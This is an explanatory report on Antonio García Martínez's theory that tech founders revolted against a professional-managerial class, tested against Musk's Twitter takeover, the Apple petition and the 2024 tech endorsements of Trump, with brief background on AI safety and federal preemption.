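# Antonio García Martínez and the tech right's political realignment on AI policy

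## Who García Martínez is and what the tech right means

Antonio García Martínez is an American technology entrepreneur and writer, best known for *Chaos Monkeys* (2016), a memoir of his years in Silicon Valley's advertising business. He is one of several commentators who have tried to explain why part of the technology industry, which had reliably given money to the Democratic Party for decades, moved to the right in the 2020s. He describes the shift as a class conflict in which founders and owners rebelled against the salaried professionals who staff and manage their companies. It matters for artificial intelligence because some of the founders and investors who backed Donald Trump in 2024 also pressed for lighter regulation of AI.

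### Working life

García Martínez draws a line between founders and employees, and he has been a founder twice and an employee several times. He started in finance, as a strategist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. His speaker's biography, the Federalist Society's *Antonio García Martínez*, lists that job and a doctoral programme at Berkeley from which he was still officially on leave. He then co-founded AdGrok, whose software helped businesses buy search advertising on Google, and ran it as chief executive. Twitter bought the company for an undisclosed price, Kerr (2011) reported in *Twitter buys AdGrok to boost advertising*. AdGrok announced the sale on 31 May 2011.

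García Martínez joined Facebook instead of going to Twitter with his company. Adweek's *Facebook hires and departures* dates his arrival to April 2011, some weeks before the announcement. As a product manager, he decided what a team of engineers would build, and he led the development of the Facebook Exchange, an automated market in which advertisers bid to show Facebook users ads based on what those users had looked at elsewhere on the web. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later credited him with also shipping Facebook's first versions of keyword and audience targeting, in a statement that appears in TipRanks' *Coinbase acquires Spindl, terms not disclosed*. Coinbase had just bought his company Spindl, so it had an interest in praising him, but Adweek had already named him as the force behind the Exchange when he left Facebook in 2013.

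*Chaos Monkeys* came out three years later. The title comes from a program that shuts down a company's servers at random to test whether the service can survive, and García Martínez applied it to what startups do to the rest of society. He was already an ad man, and the book made him a public commentator too. In 2021, after a job at Apple had ended within weeks, he turned to writing full time and relaunched his newsletter, The Pull Request. In a post titled *Merging to master*, he wrote that the founders of Substack, the newsletter platform, had given him an advance, which he compared to a startup's first round of funding and called a debt. He promised two posts a week. One of his planned subjects was the loneliness of Americans who, he wrote, belong to "no functioning organization other than a corporation". The remark gives some idea of why he would look for politics inside companies.

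After a short period of full-time writing, García Martínez founded Spindl in 2022, applying his earlier work in advertising technology to cryptocurrency. Spindl's software showed advertisers which ads led to transactions on a blockchain, the shared public ledger behind cryptocurrencies. It tracked users from clicking an ad to connecting a digital wallet to making a transaction, then used that record to target the next ad. Coinbase, the largest crypto exchange in the United States, bought the company on 31 January 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to The Block's *Coinbase acquires web3 adtech platform Spindl* (2025). García Martínez wrote in Spindl's announcement that the company would become a product team inside Base, a network Coinbase built on top of the Ethereum blockchain.

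Base is his last known employer. He was still publishing on Spindl's blog in July 2025, when its ads were about to appear inside the Base app. A year later, according to Roberts (2026) in *Coinbase’s big Base mistake offers an important lesson for the crypto industry*, Coinbase gave up on making the app a social network, moved its leader, Jesse Pollak, to a less visible role, and hired the trader Jordan Fish to run the app, which is now devoted entirely to finance. Roberts does not mention García Martínez or the advertising team, and it is unclear whether he kept his job.

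Since 2022, García Martínez's income has depended on crypto, first through a startup that sold services to crypto companies and then through Coinbase. Crypto policy was at stake in the 2024 election. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, was suing Coinbase, and Trump was promising the industry friendlier treatment. So García Martínez stood to gain from the political shift he was explaining, even before Coinbase hired him. That does not make his explanation wrong, but it is a reason to check it against evidence that does not come from him or from people in his position. His stake in AI policy looks much smaller, although Roberts notes that Base also produced a payments protocol for AI agents from which Coinbase could profit.

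### Where he comments on politics

García Martínez has published his political opinions mainly on X (formerly Twitter), in the newsletter, and on the podcast *Moment of Zen*. These sources differ in what they can show about his views.

García Martínez's posts on X record his exact words on a given day, and his argument about founders and managers first reached a wide audience there, in a 2022 thread about Elon Musk. But posts are short, often half joking, and easy to misread outside the exchange that prompted them. In *Merging to master* he compared posting on Twitter to street-corner drug dealing and called it, after Hobbes, "nasty, brutish, and short".

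The newsletter is better evidence, since he argues at length there and had time to revise. However, one archived list of García Martínez's posts in *The Pull Request* ends on 5 August 2022 with a piece about blockchain communities, and the three before it are also about crypto. Earlier that year he wrote about free speech online, the war in Ukraine and a documentary on the Capitol riot. All of these posts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and nearly all of the public fight over AI regulation. They can show how he thought about class and institutions before he went back to running a company, but not what he thought of the 2024 campaign or of any AI bill. The Spindl blog does not show this either, because its posts from October 2024 to July 2025 are about advertising.

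That leaves the podcast, which did run through the election. García Martínez hosts it with Erik Torenberg, an investor and media entrepreneur, and Dan Romero, a former Coinbase executive. Pod Engine's *Moment of Zen* page lists 234 episodes between December 2022 and August 2025 and has transcripts for 138 of them. The other 96 can only be checked by listening, so finding nothing on a subject in the transcripts does not prove that he never spoke about it.

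Only García Martínez's own words on Moment of Zen can count as his position, not what a guest says to a co-host. The site's description of a March 2024 episode about the prospect of an American civil war lists only Torenberg and Romero with the guest. A few weeks later, García Martínez was on two episodes in a row, one about crypto, memes and politics, and the other with the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson about AI and religion. The episodes in between featured a series of guests and set out no manifesto or party line. One guest was Curtis Yarvin, a writer who favours monarchy over democracy, and his remarks are evidence of his own views.

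### The tech right

In this report, the tech right means the founders, investors and commentators in the technology industry who moved toward the political right in the 2020s. The term excludes most people who work in the industry.

RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) says the term "tech right" seems to come from a 2023 newsletter post by Richard Hanania, a political writer with no background in technology. In *Why the Tech Right Failed* (2026), Hanania makes the safer claim that he was the first writer to "popularize" it.

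The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had been warning about an ideology they called TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Hanania, who wrote *Understanding the Tech Right*, thought they had noticed something real but wanted a friendlier label for it. He defined the tech right as combining the right's acceptance of inequality with the left's openness to change. From this he derived support for free markets, a belief that biology explains much of why people's lives turn out differently, and opposition to diversity programmes. He was writing as an advocate who hoped to recruit for the movement, so his essay is a good guide to how sympathisers saw themselves but a poor basis for judging whether they were right.

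Hanania's original examples included Musk, the investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, and Brian Armstrong, whom he praised for shutting down political activism at his company, Coinbase. García Martínez has worked for Armstrong since 2025.

Hanania also suggested why technology in particular produced such people. He noted that the industry's employees give overwhelmingly to Democrats, while donations from its chief executives and corporate political committees are more evenly split. He attributed this to temperament, arguing that someone who starts a company in a garage is more likely to question received opinion than someone who joins an established organisation with a large bureaucracy. García Martínez makes a similar argument, but he explains founders' dissent by what they own and who is challenging their control of it, rather than by their temperament.

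Libertarians are the closest to the tech right of several groups that are easily confused with it. Hanania conceded that the tech right's programme is largely libertarian, but he saw two main differences. Libertarians oppose almost all government spending, while the tech right makes an exception for science and advanced technology, which he allowed might be partly out of self-interest. Libertarian donors have also paid for campaigns to soften criminal sentencing, whereas the tech right wants strict policing.

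The tech right's coalition partner, the populist right, wants less immigration and more protection from trade, and parts of it are sympathetic to labour unions and public pensions. The tech right, as Hanania described it, wanted roughly the opposite on each issue. In 2023 he called the alliance "a marriage of convenience" based on a shared dislike of progressive cultural politics, and hoped the technologists would pull the Republican Party toward markets and expertise. By 2026 he had concluded that the populists had influenced the technologists instead. Members of the tech right he knew personally had come to doubt the 2020 election result and the scientific consensus on mRNA vaccines, and he found it hard to talk them out of it.

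The Argument, a political magazine, draws the boundary differently. It accepts that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz look like allies of convenience who wanted deregulation. But it argues that populism attracted a second group of technologists, around Thiel, from the start and "isn't a distasteful compromise" for them. If that is right, Hanania's separation never applied to some of the people he named. Religious and traditional conservatives have kept their distance from the tech right. jasmi.news, a newsletter on the culture of the technology industry, describes their complaint that the tech right lacks a Christian moral compass and accepts too much social harm now for the sake of later growth.

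Accelerationists hold that AI should develop as fast as possible and that attempts to slow it do more harm than good. The best-known version, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, took its name as a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc caught on with many technologists who had nothing to do with AI, because it responded to a wider public distrust of their industry. Accelerationism is a view about technology rather than party politics, so an accelerationist can vote for Democrats. Members of the tech right, at least in 2023, could also worry about AI. Hanania wrote that some of them thought the "AI doomers" had a good argument, and the original definition of the tech right did not include hostility to AI safety.

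It is unclear whether all this amounts to a realignment, meaning a lasting change in which party or coalition a group supports rather than a choice made for one election. Silicon Valley's starting point was fairly clearly Democratic, since RealClearBooks puts the party's share of its political donations since the turn of the millennium at 70 to 80 percent. Some of the movement came before Trump's 2024 campaign, since Musk, Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale had first supported Ron DeSantis, his rival for the Republican nomination. Later developments are harder to interpret. Hanania reported in 2026 that Andreessen's firm was spending unprecedented sums on the midterm elections, while The Argument relayed one observer's impression of "a sense of embarrassment" among the deregulators after a year of Trump's second term. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, another of Hanania's examples, expected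 the label "tech right" to go out of date. In an interview discussed in *Neither Left nor Right but Tech*, he placed technologists to the capitalist right of the Democrats for the time being, and thought that after the coming election they might be to the "internationalist left" of the Republicans.

### AI safety and federal preemption

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities before release and laws that require developers to disclose risks. Its advocates tend to want evidence that a powerful system is safe before it is used, while accelerationists respond that people can learn what is dangerous only by building and using these systems.

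Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can override the states on a subject within its powers, even without setting detailed rules of its own. The best-known attempt in AI policy was a moratorium proposed in Congress in 2025, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for several years.

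## The argument that founders are revolting against managers

García Martínez made his best-known argument about founders and managers in a short thread about Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company three weeks earlier for $44 billion and was firing much of its staff. On 18 November, García Martínez (2022) described this as "a revolt by entrepreneurial capital against the professional-managerial class regime". Entrepreneurial capital here means founders and owners who control the companies they built or bought. The argument has four premises:

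1. Managers, not owners, hold power in large organisations, and especially in large tech companies.
2. Most workplace disputes in tech over "woke" causes are conflicts between middle managers and founders.
3. Musk overturned this order by firing the managers.
4. The managerial class, which includes the press, therefore needs Twitter to fail, because its success would encourage other owners to do the same.

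García Martínez wrote the thread about one company and did not mention an election, a party or AI. A few weeks later, Vox's *The 80-year-old book that explains Elon Musk* (2022) used the thread to explain the politics of right-leaning founders in general.

The term "professional-managerial class" is older than the thread and comes from the left. The blogger baazaa (2024), in *The Managerial Class*, traces it to Barbara and John Ehrenreich, who saw the upper middle class replacing workers as the main constituency of left-wing politics. baazaa thinks it makes social sense to group professionals with managers, since they go to the same schools. But a junior HR employee has much less power at work than the head of a division. García Martínez stretched the term further, to HR departments, people working on environmental and social goals, and "Skittles-hair people with mouse-clicking jobs". Even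 a sympathetic writer might object to this. Hanania, in *Plutocracy*, an essay about Musk's purchase of Twitter, dislikes the phrase "managerial class" because it implies that everyone with a degree or an office job helps to run society, when he thinks only a very small group does. The label is loose enough to cover AI safety staff and regulators too.

### What he took from Burnham

García Martínez credited the idea to James Burnham, an American political theorist who started as a Trotskyist and became a hero of the conservative movement. Burnham (1941), in *The Managerial Revolution*, agreed with Marxists that capitalism was ending but did not think the workers would take over. George Orwell, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, summed up the thesis as "Capitalism is disappearing, but Socialism is not replacing it." As Vox explains Burnham's reasoning, modern industry had become too large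 and complex for owners to run, so they hired managers to coordinate the work. The managers came to control production in practice, while the owners controlled it only on paper. Burnham thought this could not last, and he expected the managers to take power formally too, by having the state take over industry. He believed Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were already examples of this.

García Martínez kept the idea that managers were displacing owners, but he changed who the managers were. Burnham meant the people who ran production, such as operating executives, plant superintendents and the heads of government bureaus. He excluded even engineers and scientists, whom he considered "merely highly skilled workers", as the Marxist Tony Cliff pointed out in a critique he wrote under the name Tsur (1943). Most of the people García Martínez complained about do not direct production. He also saw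 them as ruling inside private companies, while Burnham thought managers could secure their rule only under state ownership.

The two men also disagree about whether companies need managers. For Burnham, managers gain power because nobody else can do their job. García Martínez called the people Musk was firing "a parasitic weight around any organization's neck". If he was right, and Twitter could do better without them, they never had the kind of power Burnham described. They may have had some other kind, but García Martínez did not explain where it came from.

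Burnham's record as a forecaster is poor. He expected capitalism to collapse, Germany to win the Second World War and state-run industry to prove more efficient than private industry. Hanania (2024), in *James Burnham Got Almost Everything Wrong*, suggests that admirers see many managers and bureaucrats and conclude that Burnham was a prophet without reading his book. Orwell's theory of why Burnham went wrong, in a passage reprinted in Longform's *James Burnham and the Managerial Revolution*, was that people who worship power tend to assume that whoever is winning now will go on winning.

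Still, someone can reject Burnham's forecasts and accept his description of how companies work. Compact, a political magazine, summarises that description as the theory that control of the economy has passed from owners to the bureaucrats who administer it. According to Vox, Marc Andreessen considers Burnham's work the best account of how society and politics are organised today, and Mahoney, in *Flawed Prophet*, finds that Burnham's reputation is rising fastest among some of Trump's most ardent supporters. These admirers don't have to believe that nationalisation is coming. But without the forecasts, Burnham's authority adds little support to the argument, and the claim that managers control companies needs separate evidence.

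### Whether managers or owners are in control

Vox objects that owners can fire managers. Burnham himself wrote that under capitalism "the manager is never secure", which is why he thought managers could not rule while private owners remained. Musk bought Twitter and fired its managers, which Vox takes as evidence that owners still have the power Burnham described.

The best reply comes from García Martínez's podcast co-host, Torenberg, who argues in *Burnham, Elon, and The Revenge of Entrepreneurial Capitalism* that legal ownership means little when thousands of people share it. Before Musk, Twitter's shareholders included the investment firms Vanguard and BlackRock as well as Saudi investors, but in Torenberg's view its managers ran the company. Because managers depend on salaries more than shares, he expects them to avoid risk, protect their jobs and even enlarge the problems their departments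 exist to solve. So Musk could fire Twitter's managers in November 2022 only because he had just paid $44 billion to take sole control.

That answer works well for Twitter but less well for the large tech companies that García Martínez singled out, many of which have a founder firmly in control. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, which had cut 21,000 jobs by July 2023, according to The Intercept (2023). Brian Armstrong had stopped political activism at Coinbase without a change of ownership. A founder might still put up with activist employees because engineers are hard to replace and bad publicity hurts the business. But then the employees' power comes from the job market, and it will shrink when jobs are scarce.

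Torenberg's version also puts some of the tech right on the managers' side of the conflict. He notes that professional investors mostly manage other people's money, often for fees, and counts them as part of managerial capitalism. That describes most venture capitalists, including Andreessen, whose work Torenberg says introduced him to the subject.

### The petition at Apple

García Martínez was himself the target of a staff revolt at Apple in May 2021. Apple had hired him in April to work on its advertising business. When the news came out, employees shared passages from *Chaos Monkeys*, including one that called most women in the San Francisco Bay Area "soft and weak". Their petition demanded an investigation into how Apple had "missed or ignored" his published views on women and people of color, and a plan to stop it from happening again. Recode (2021) reported that nearly 2,000 people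 had signed by the evening of 12 May. Within hours of the petition reaching Eddy Cue, a senior executive, Apple announced that García Martínez no longer worked there. It said that "behavior that demeans or discriminates against people" had no place at the company.

García Martínez replied on Twitter two days later, in posts that iPhone in Canada's *Controversial Engineer Fired by Apple Speaks Out Over ‘False’ Claims* (2021) reproduces. He said that Apple had approached him through a former colleague, knew about the book and had questioned his references about it at length. He called the suggestion that he had behaved badly at Apple "defamatory and categorically false". According to Reuters' *'Chaos Monkeys' author calls Apple's statement on his departure defamatory* (2021), he also said Apple had fired him "in a snap decision". He has long said that critics quote the passage out of context,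 because he was comparing other women unfavourably with a former partner.

The theory that founders are revolting against managers does not fit Apple's firing of García Martínez well, because no founder was involved. Steve Jobs had died in 2011, and Tim Cook, a professional manager, ran the company. The petitioners were not a managerial class in Burnham's sense either. Recode describes them as rank-and-file employees and says this was one of the first known times that a sizable group of them had got Apple's management to reverse a decision. Managers both recruited and fired García Martínez, who was himself a salaried employee. *Apple parts ways with employee amid backlash* (Axios, 2021) cites sources who described his job as a lower-level engineering role.

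A defender of the theory could answer that Apple gave in only because salaried executives were running it, and that a founder with full control would have told the petitioners to get back to work. Recode reports a version of this view, that García Martínez's writing might not have mattered much at Apple under Jobs. The claim is plausible, but nobody can test it.

Apple's other disputes that spring suggest that its employees generally had little power. A week after the petition became public, a group of Muslim employees asked for a statement in support of Palestine, and Cook did not respond, according to reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Employees Are Writing Lengthy Internal Letters That Keep Getting Leaked*. Other employees wrote to oppose Apple's return-to-office plan and complained of feeling "actively ignored", as iMore's *Apple employees blast return-to-office plans in leaked internal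 letter* reported. The petition against García Martínez made a request that was much easier to grant. It did not even ask Apple to fire him, as Noah Carl noted in UnHerd's *Apple’s casual sacrifice of Antonio García Martínez* (2021). Carl, who took García Martínez's side, thought that Apple had trapped itself with its own promises about inclusion and fired him to calm people down. This looks like managers protecting a company's reputation by firing a new hire.

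Soon after Apple fired him, García Martínez accused the company of pretending not to have known about his book. In the same interview, for UnHerd's *Fired Apple employee* (2021), he criticised political activism at work and the idea that a company is a family or can solve social problems like a government. He did not blame a managerial class, though he may already have been thinking about Burnham. He had a personal reason to welcome what Musk did eighteen months later.

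### Twitter after the dismissals

Twitter is a better test because an owner did take control and fire thousands of people. The company had about 7,500 staff before the sale, according to Fortune (2022). The Intercept put the number fired at 6,500 by the following July.

Some of what Musk said and did supports García Martínez's reading, because it plainly connected his employees' politics with their discipline. In New Statesman (2026), Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff report that Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the far left had used Twitter to spread a "mind virus". On 22 November 2022, four days after the thread, Musk posted a video of old "#StayWoke" T-shirts from a closet at Twitter's headquarters, followed by a picture of a new shirt that read "#Stay@Work". Slobodian and Tarnoff, who are critics of Musk, also call what he did a counter-revolution.

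But the dismissals went beyond HR and middle management. Schiffer (2024), who wrote a book about the takeover, says Musk fired many of the people who knew how to run Twitter's infrastructure. Engineers he brought in from Tesla thought the service could run on one US data centre, but when the company later put stability ahead of speed, executives decided it needed four. The Economist's *Elon Musk's challenge to management thinking* noted early reports that Twitter was asking some of those it had fired to return. Firing engineers and then trying to rehire them looks more like hurried cost-cutting than a revolt against managers.

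Managers and founders also did not take the sides the theory predicts. When Musk became Twitter's largest shareholder in April 2022, one senior engineering director was "ecstatic", according to *Elon's Birdcage*, a New York magazine article. Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter, had been its chief executive for years until 2021, so the staff García Martínez described had built up their position under a founder. The theory works better if it is about owners with a controlling stake, which Musk had and Dorsey did not, but then it has little to do with founding a company.

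Twitter kept running, which surprised many people and counts in García Martínez's favour. Fortune reported in December 2022 that business leaders were impressed that Twitter had cut so deeply without a perceptible decline for users. The company's finances did much worse. According to New Statesman, Musk had paid more than eight times Twitter's 2021 revenue. Twitter stopped publishing regular accounts once he took it private, but Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

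The political theorist Benjamin Studebaker (2022), in *A Class Analysis of the Twitter Crisis*, had explained why this might happen. Advertisers, who supplied most of Twitter's money, wanted it to moderate content and did not believe that Musk could keep doing so after firing so many people. Programmable Mutter's *The cult of the founders* argues more broadly that founders are good at inspiring small, elite groups and bad at managing complex systems of rules. Moderating a social network requires such a system. Even Musk brought in a professional manager, Linda Yaccarino, as chief executive in 2023, within a year of the takeover. A management expert told Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk must cede spotlight to Twitter CEO Linda Yaccarino*, that Musk should step back and let her lead.

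By 2026 Twitter, renamed X, was no longer a separate business. Musk's AI company xAI had bought it, and his rocket company SpaceX had then absorbed xAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each deal, so the deals are not evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid for X. García Martínez's test was whether Twitter would emerge "stronger than before". It survived with a fraction of its staff, but its main business, advertising, had become weaker.

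### Whether anyone needed Twitter to fail

García Martínez's last premise is the hardest to test because he never said what result would count against it. He can read press criticism of Musk as the managerial class defending itself. If Twitter does well, he can say Musk has beaten that class, and if it does badly, he can say the class got what it wanted.

Another follower of Burnham used the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. The Federalist's *Elon Musk Couldn't Fix Twitter Even If He Wanted To* (2023) argued six months after the takeover that the managerial elite was still dominant and that Musk, though owner and chief executive, "does not run the company". If the theory fits both a successful revolt and an impossible one, the events at Twitter can do little to confirm it.

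Two days after the thread, Studebaker offered a rival explanation of the hostility to Musk. He pointed out that Twitter's professionals were wage-earners without even a union, and wrote that they "don't dominate anything." He argued that they held conventional liberal views because employers hire and promote people who hold them, and those employers answer to owners with the same views. He saw a fight between Musk and the rest of the capitalist class, with Twitter's staff as pawns. Unlike García Martínez, he made testable predictions. He thought the other capitalists would make Musk's life so unpleasant that he would have to sell Twitter or run it conventionally. Musk did hire an advertising executive to run it, but he sold it only to another of his own companies. Studebaker's account explains the advertisers' behaviour better than García Martínez's does, but it overestimates their power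 over someone as rich as Musk.

García Martínez's premise includes a checkable claim, that other bosses would copy Musk if he got away with it. Some wanted to. Alan Sugar, the British businessman, warned staff at Google and Facebook, "You might be next", in a post that Fortune quoted. Washington Examiner's *Tech’s highly paid versions of Homer Simpson won’t be missed* suggested that the cuts at Twitter could have a domino effect. Large layoffs followed elsewhere, though companies also had economic reasons for them. The clearest imitation came in 2026, when Ryan Breslow, founder and chief executive of the payments company Bolt, said he had abolished its entire HR department. Daily Friend's *Gutting firms of HR may save the future of work* (2026) praised him for it, while noting that Bolt's value had dropped from $11 billion in 2022 to about $300 million. Bolt's troubles went back to 2023,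 so abolishing HR cannot have caused them, and it is too early to know whether it will help.

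## Why some tech figures backed Trump in 2024

In 2022, García Martínez described a revolt by entrepreneurial capital against a managerial class. His only evidence was Elon Musk's firing of staff at Twitter. In July 2024, Musk and several other rich technologists endorsed Donald Trump, many of them within a few days of each other. If García Martínez was right about the revolt, their reasons for backing Trump should reflect it.

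### The endorsements

Musk endorsed Trump on X on 13 July 2024, soon after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. His post wished Trump a quick recovery and gave no policy reasons. The Nation (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Musk was committing $45 million a month to America PAC, a new super PAC. Musk disputed the figure. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. America PAC's other backers included Joe Lonsdale and the twins Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded a crypto exchange.

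Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump at much greater length in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a 16 July episode of their podcast (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). They compared the candidates on crypto, AI and taxes, asked which would be better for "Little Tech", their firm's name for startups, and chose Trump. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen argued that an anti-capitalist wing of the Democratic Party threatened to tax startups and venture capital into oblivion. He gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs and told The Free Press that the Biden administration had "seething contempt" for tech. He and Horowitz had met senior White House staff that May. According to *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, the Transnational Institute's critical history of Silicon Valley's right wing, they were shocked by what they heard about a second Biden term.

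David Sacks had backed Trump earlier. In June he hosted a dinner at which members of his podcast, *All-In*, urged Trump to choose JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, as his running mate. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) also covers Sacks's argument with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Sacks treated the two presidencies as an A/B test, in which a company tries two versions of a product on users, and thought Trump's had done better. Hoffman replied that the economy had grown under Biden and that the comparison actually favored Biden.

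Hoffman does not fit easily into any theory about founders as a class. He had worked at PayPal with Musk and Sacks, founded a company and become an investor, but he was the industry's most prominent Biden supporter. After Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the candidate, other investors organised as VCs for Kamala.

### What García Martínez said about the election

García Martínez is not known to have endorsed any 2024 candidate, or to have explained in an essay or recording from 2024 to 2026 why technologists supported Trump. He may have commented on X or in an untranscribed episode of *Moment of Zen*.

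The podcast covered the election, but its notes for those episodes do not name García Martínez as a speaker. Its page on Castbox, a podcast app, lists a guest analysing the polls with Torenberg before the election, the economist Noah Smith explaining afterwards why Harris lost, and the podcasters Rudyard Lynch and Samo Burja discussing Trump's victory.

He did take part in a discussion of the subject nearly two years earlier. In the 2023 Moment of Zen episode *The Realignment on Silicon Valley & DC, Trump vs DeSantis*, the three hosts spoke with Saagar Enjeti and Marshall Kosloff, who present a politics podcast called *The Realignment*. About twelve minutes cover "political and class realignments" and ten cover Trump against DeSantis, but the episode notes don't show who argued what. Only one chapter title mentions García Martínez, and it doesn't give his topic, only that he "thinks we stopped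 recording and goes off".

His dislike of left-wing government is easier to document. Soon after founding Spindl, he told an audience in Miami, his home town, that the city had always taken in "refugees from failed left-wing regimes like Cuba, Venezuela, and California", according to the journalist Kaminer. He was joking while promoting Miami to technologists, and many people who would find it funny did not vote for Trump. It was other people who applied his 2022 argument to the 2024 election.

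### Founders against managers, or against workers

The explanation closest to García Martínez's comes from the left. In *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, published in Unpopular Front after the election, John Ganz wrote that most of the tech sector had stayed with the Democrats, while a fraction made up of "entrepreneurial capitalists" had gone over to Trump. He thinks this fraction wants to break the professional-managerial class by laying off managers, replacing staff with AI wherever possible and taking control of what people read. His example is Musk's Twitter. He saw DOGE, the project to cut the federal government that Musk later led, as the same attack on other professionals. Ganz calls this revolt, which García Martínez had welcomed, "clear-eyed class war on the part of the capitalists".

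If this theory is right, the people who switched to Trump should be founders and owners who control companies, while salaried managers should have stayed with the Democrats. Those who switched should also complain mostly about their own staff.

Some of Trump's tech backers did complain about staff. Andreessen has said that students at top universities "radicalized hard" after the financial crisis, and that by 2013 a typical new Harvard graduate believed "Capitalism is evil. Tech is evil". A startup founder who backed Trump told Reboot, a technology magazine, in an anonymous interview that he had left a tech company because of colleagues who "weren't actually good" but knew how to say things a certain way. He thought of the Democrats as the party of such people. Reboot's editor summed up what he disliked as "middle manager" risk aversion. His account strongly supports García Martínez's argument,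 but he is only one anonymous source.

Semafor's reporting fits badly with García Martínez's view that founders were revolting against salaried managers. Its reporter wrote that many of the industry's most politically active people are mid-level vice presidents who got rich on stock options. According to the reporter, they had been almost unanimously against Trump, but a surprising number had drifted to the right over four years. These salaried managers own small stakes and control nothing, which weakens the argument that stock had turned them into owners.

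The timing also counts against this explanation. By July 2024 the owners had largely won the fights inside their companies. Musk and Zuckerberg had both made deep staff cuts while Biden was president, so founders did not need Trump in order to fire people.

Two writers also describe a class conflict but identify a different opponent. Schneider, in *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story*, argues that tech leaders turned right because they wanted more power over their workers, as business elites always have. During Trump's first term, engineers refused to build tools for the military and immigration enforcement, and some walked out or joined unions. Executives responded by restricting company-wide meetings and chat channels. After Musk took over Twitter and made large layoffs there, they made large layoffs too.

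In September 2026 Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Back Inside the Silicon Valley Class War*, added an account of how well-paid programmers came to think of themselves as workers. Someone earning $300,000 or $400,000 a year used to expect to join the next big startup early and become truly rich. That hope faded from the mid-2010s, as a few giants dominated the industry and fewer companies went public. Drawing on an excerpt from the book *Against Tech Oligarchy*, Marshall describes companies that hired too many people during the pandemic, while financing was cheap, and accused employees of laziness when investors lost patience. Layoffs were tempting because software keeps earning money for a while after the people who wrote it leave.

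This account explains who lost out better than García Martínez's does, since companies fired engineers as well as managers. It also explains where the staff's power came from and why they lost it. But it does not explain why owners who had already disciplined their workers needed a new president, and Andreessen and Horowitz hardly mentioned labour policy in their reasons for backing Trump.

### Money

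If economic interest drove the endorsements, the people who stood to gain most from Trump should have been the most likely to support him, regardless of how obedient their staff were. Crypto and venture investors should have led, and the heads of large, established companies should have held back. That is roughly what happened in July 2024. The chief executives of Google and Apple attended Trump's inauguration but had not campaigned for him.

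Andreessen and Horowitz said that Biden's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains was a major factor in their support for Trump. An unrealised gain is an increase in the value of an asset the owner has not sold. A founder whose shares had risen by $50 million on paper could owe tax without having received any cash, and shares in a private startup are hard to sell. Semafor's reporter thought venture capital could hardly operate under such a tax, and doubted for that reason that it would ever take effect.

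The threat to crypto was more immediate. Gary Gensler, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission under Biden, was already pursuing the industry, and Andreessen's firm and the Winklevoss twins had a lot of money in it.

Splinter's *The Political Economy of Why Silicon Valley Turned MAGA* explains that interest rates gave venture capitalists another reason to back Trump. A startup's profits usually lie years away, and higher rates make future money worth less today. Investors also need to cash out, either by selling shares to the public or by selling the company to a larger one. High rates had made public offerings difficult, and Lina Khan, Biden's chief antitrust enforcer at the Federal Trade Commission, was making acquisitions riskier. Trump wanted lower rates and had once told the central bank to cut them to "zero or less".

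But investors who cared mainly about selling startups to big companies should not have wanted Vance, who had praised Khan's work. Sacks's circle lobbied for him anyway. Biden had also subsidized the industry heavily through spending on computer chips and clean energy. The investors behind VCs for Kamala faced the same tax proposal and interest rates but supported Harris. In a January 2026 article in The Argument, Jordan McGillis writes that the break between tech and the Democrats began before Biden. If so, none of Biden's policies can be the whole cause.

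### Resentment and the date

A third explanation is that rich technologists felt insulted. If so, those who had taken the most public criticism would move furthest, and favourable policies would not win them back. In *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, subtitled "Hell hath no fury like a tech god scorned", Krugman prefers this explanation to the idea that Biden's regulations drove them away. Semafor's reporter, who is more sympathetic, similarly concluded that Musk and Andreessen saw themselves as voices of reason about "wokeness" and grew resentful at being misunderstood after waves of criticism online and in the press.

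The resentment explanation overlaps with the revolt against managers, because both involve journalists and activist employees, but the two differ on what the founders wanted. García Martínez thought they were fighting for control of their companies, yet a founder can have total control and still feel despised. In 2024, for example, Musk owned the social network on which people were insulting him.

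The three motives seem to fit different people. Andreessen and Horowitz named policies that directly affected their business, Musk's break looks more personal, and the founder in Reboot was indeed concerned about managers. None of these motives explains the timing, since staff, taxes and the press were much the same in July as in May. A book review published by LSE (2026) attributes the change to the days after the shooting, when Trump began to look likely to win.

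Noah Smith made the same point at the time in Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*. He suggested that a sizeable minority in tech had always leaned right and was now more open about it, because wearing a Trump hat no longer got an investor blackballed as it might have in 2017. Business people also had a reason to support the likely winner whatever they believed. That probably explains some of the later names on the list better than the earlier ones, since someone who only wanted to be on good terms with the next president could have waited until November, as many executives did.

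### Votes and donations

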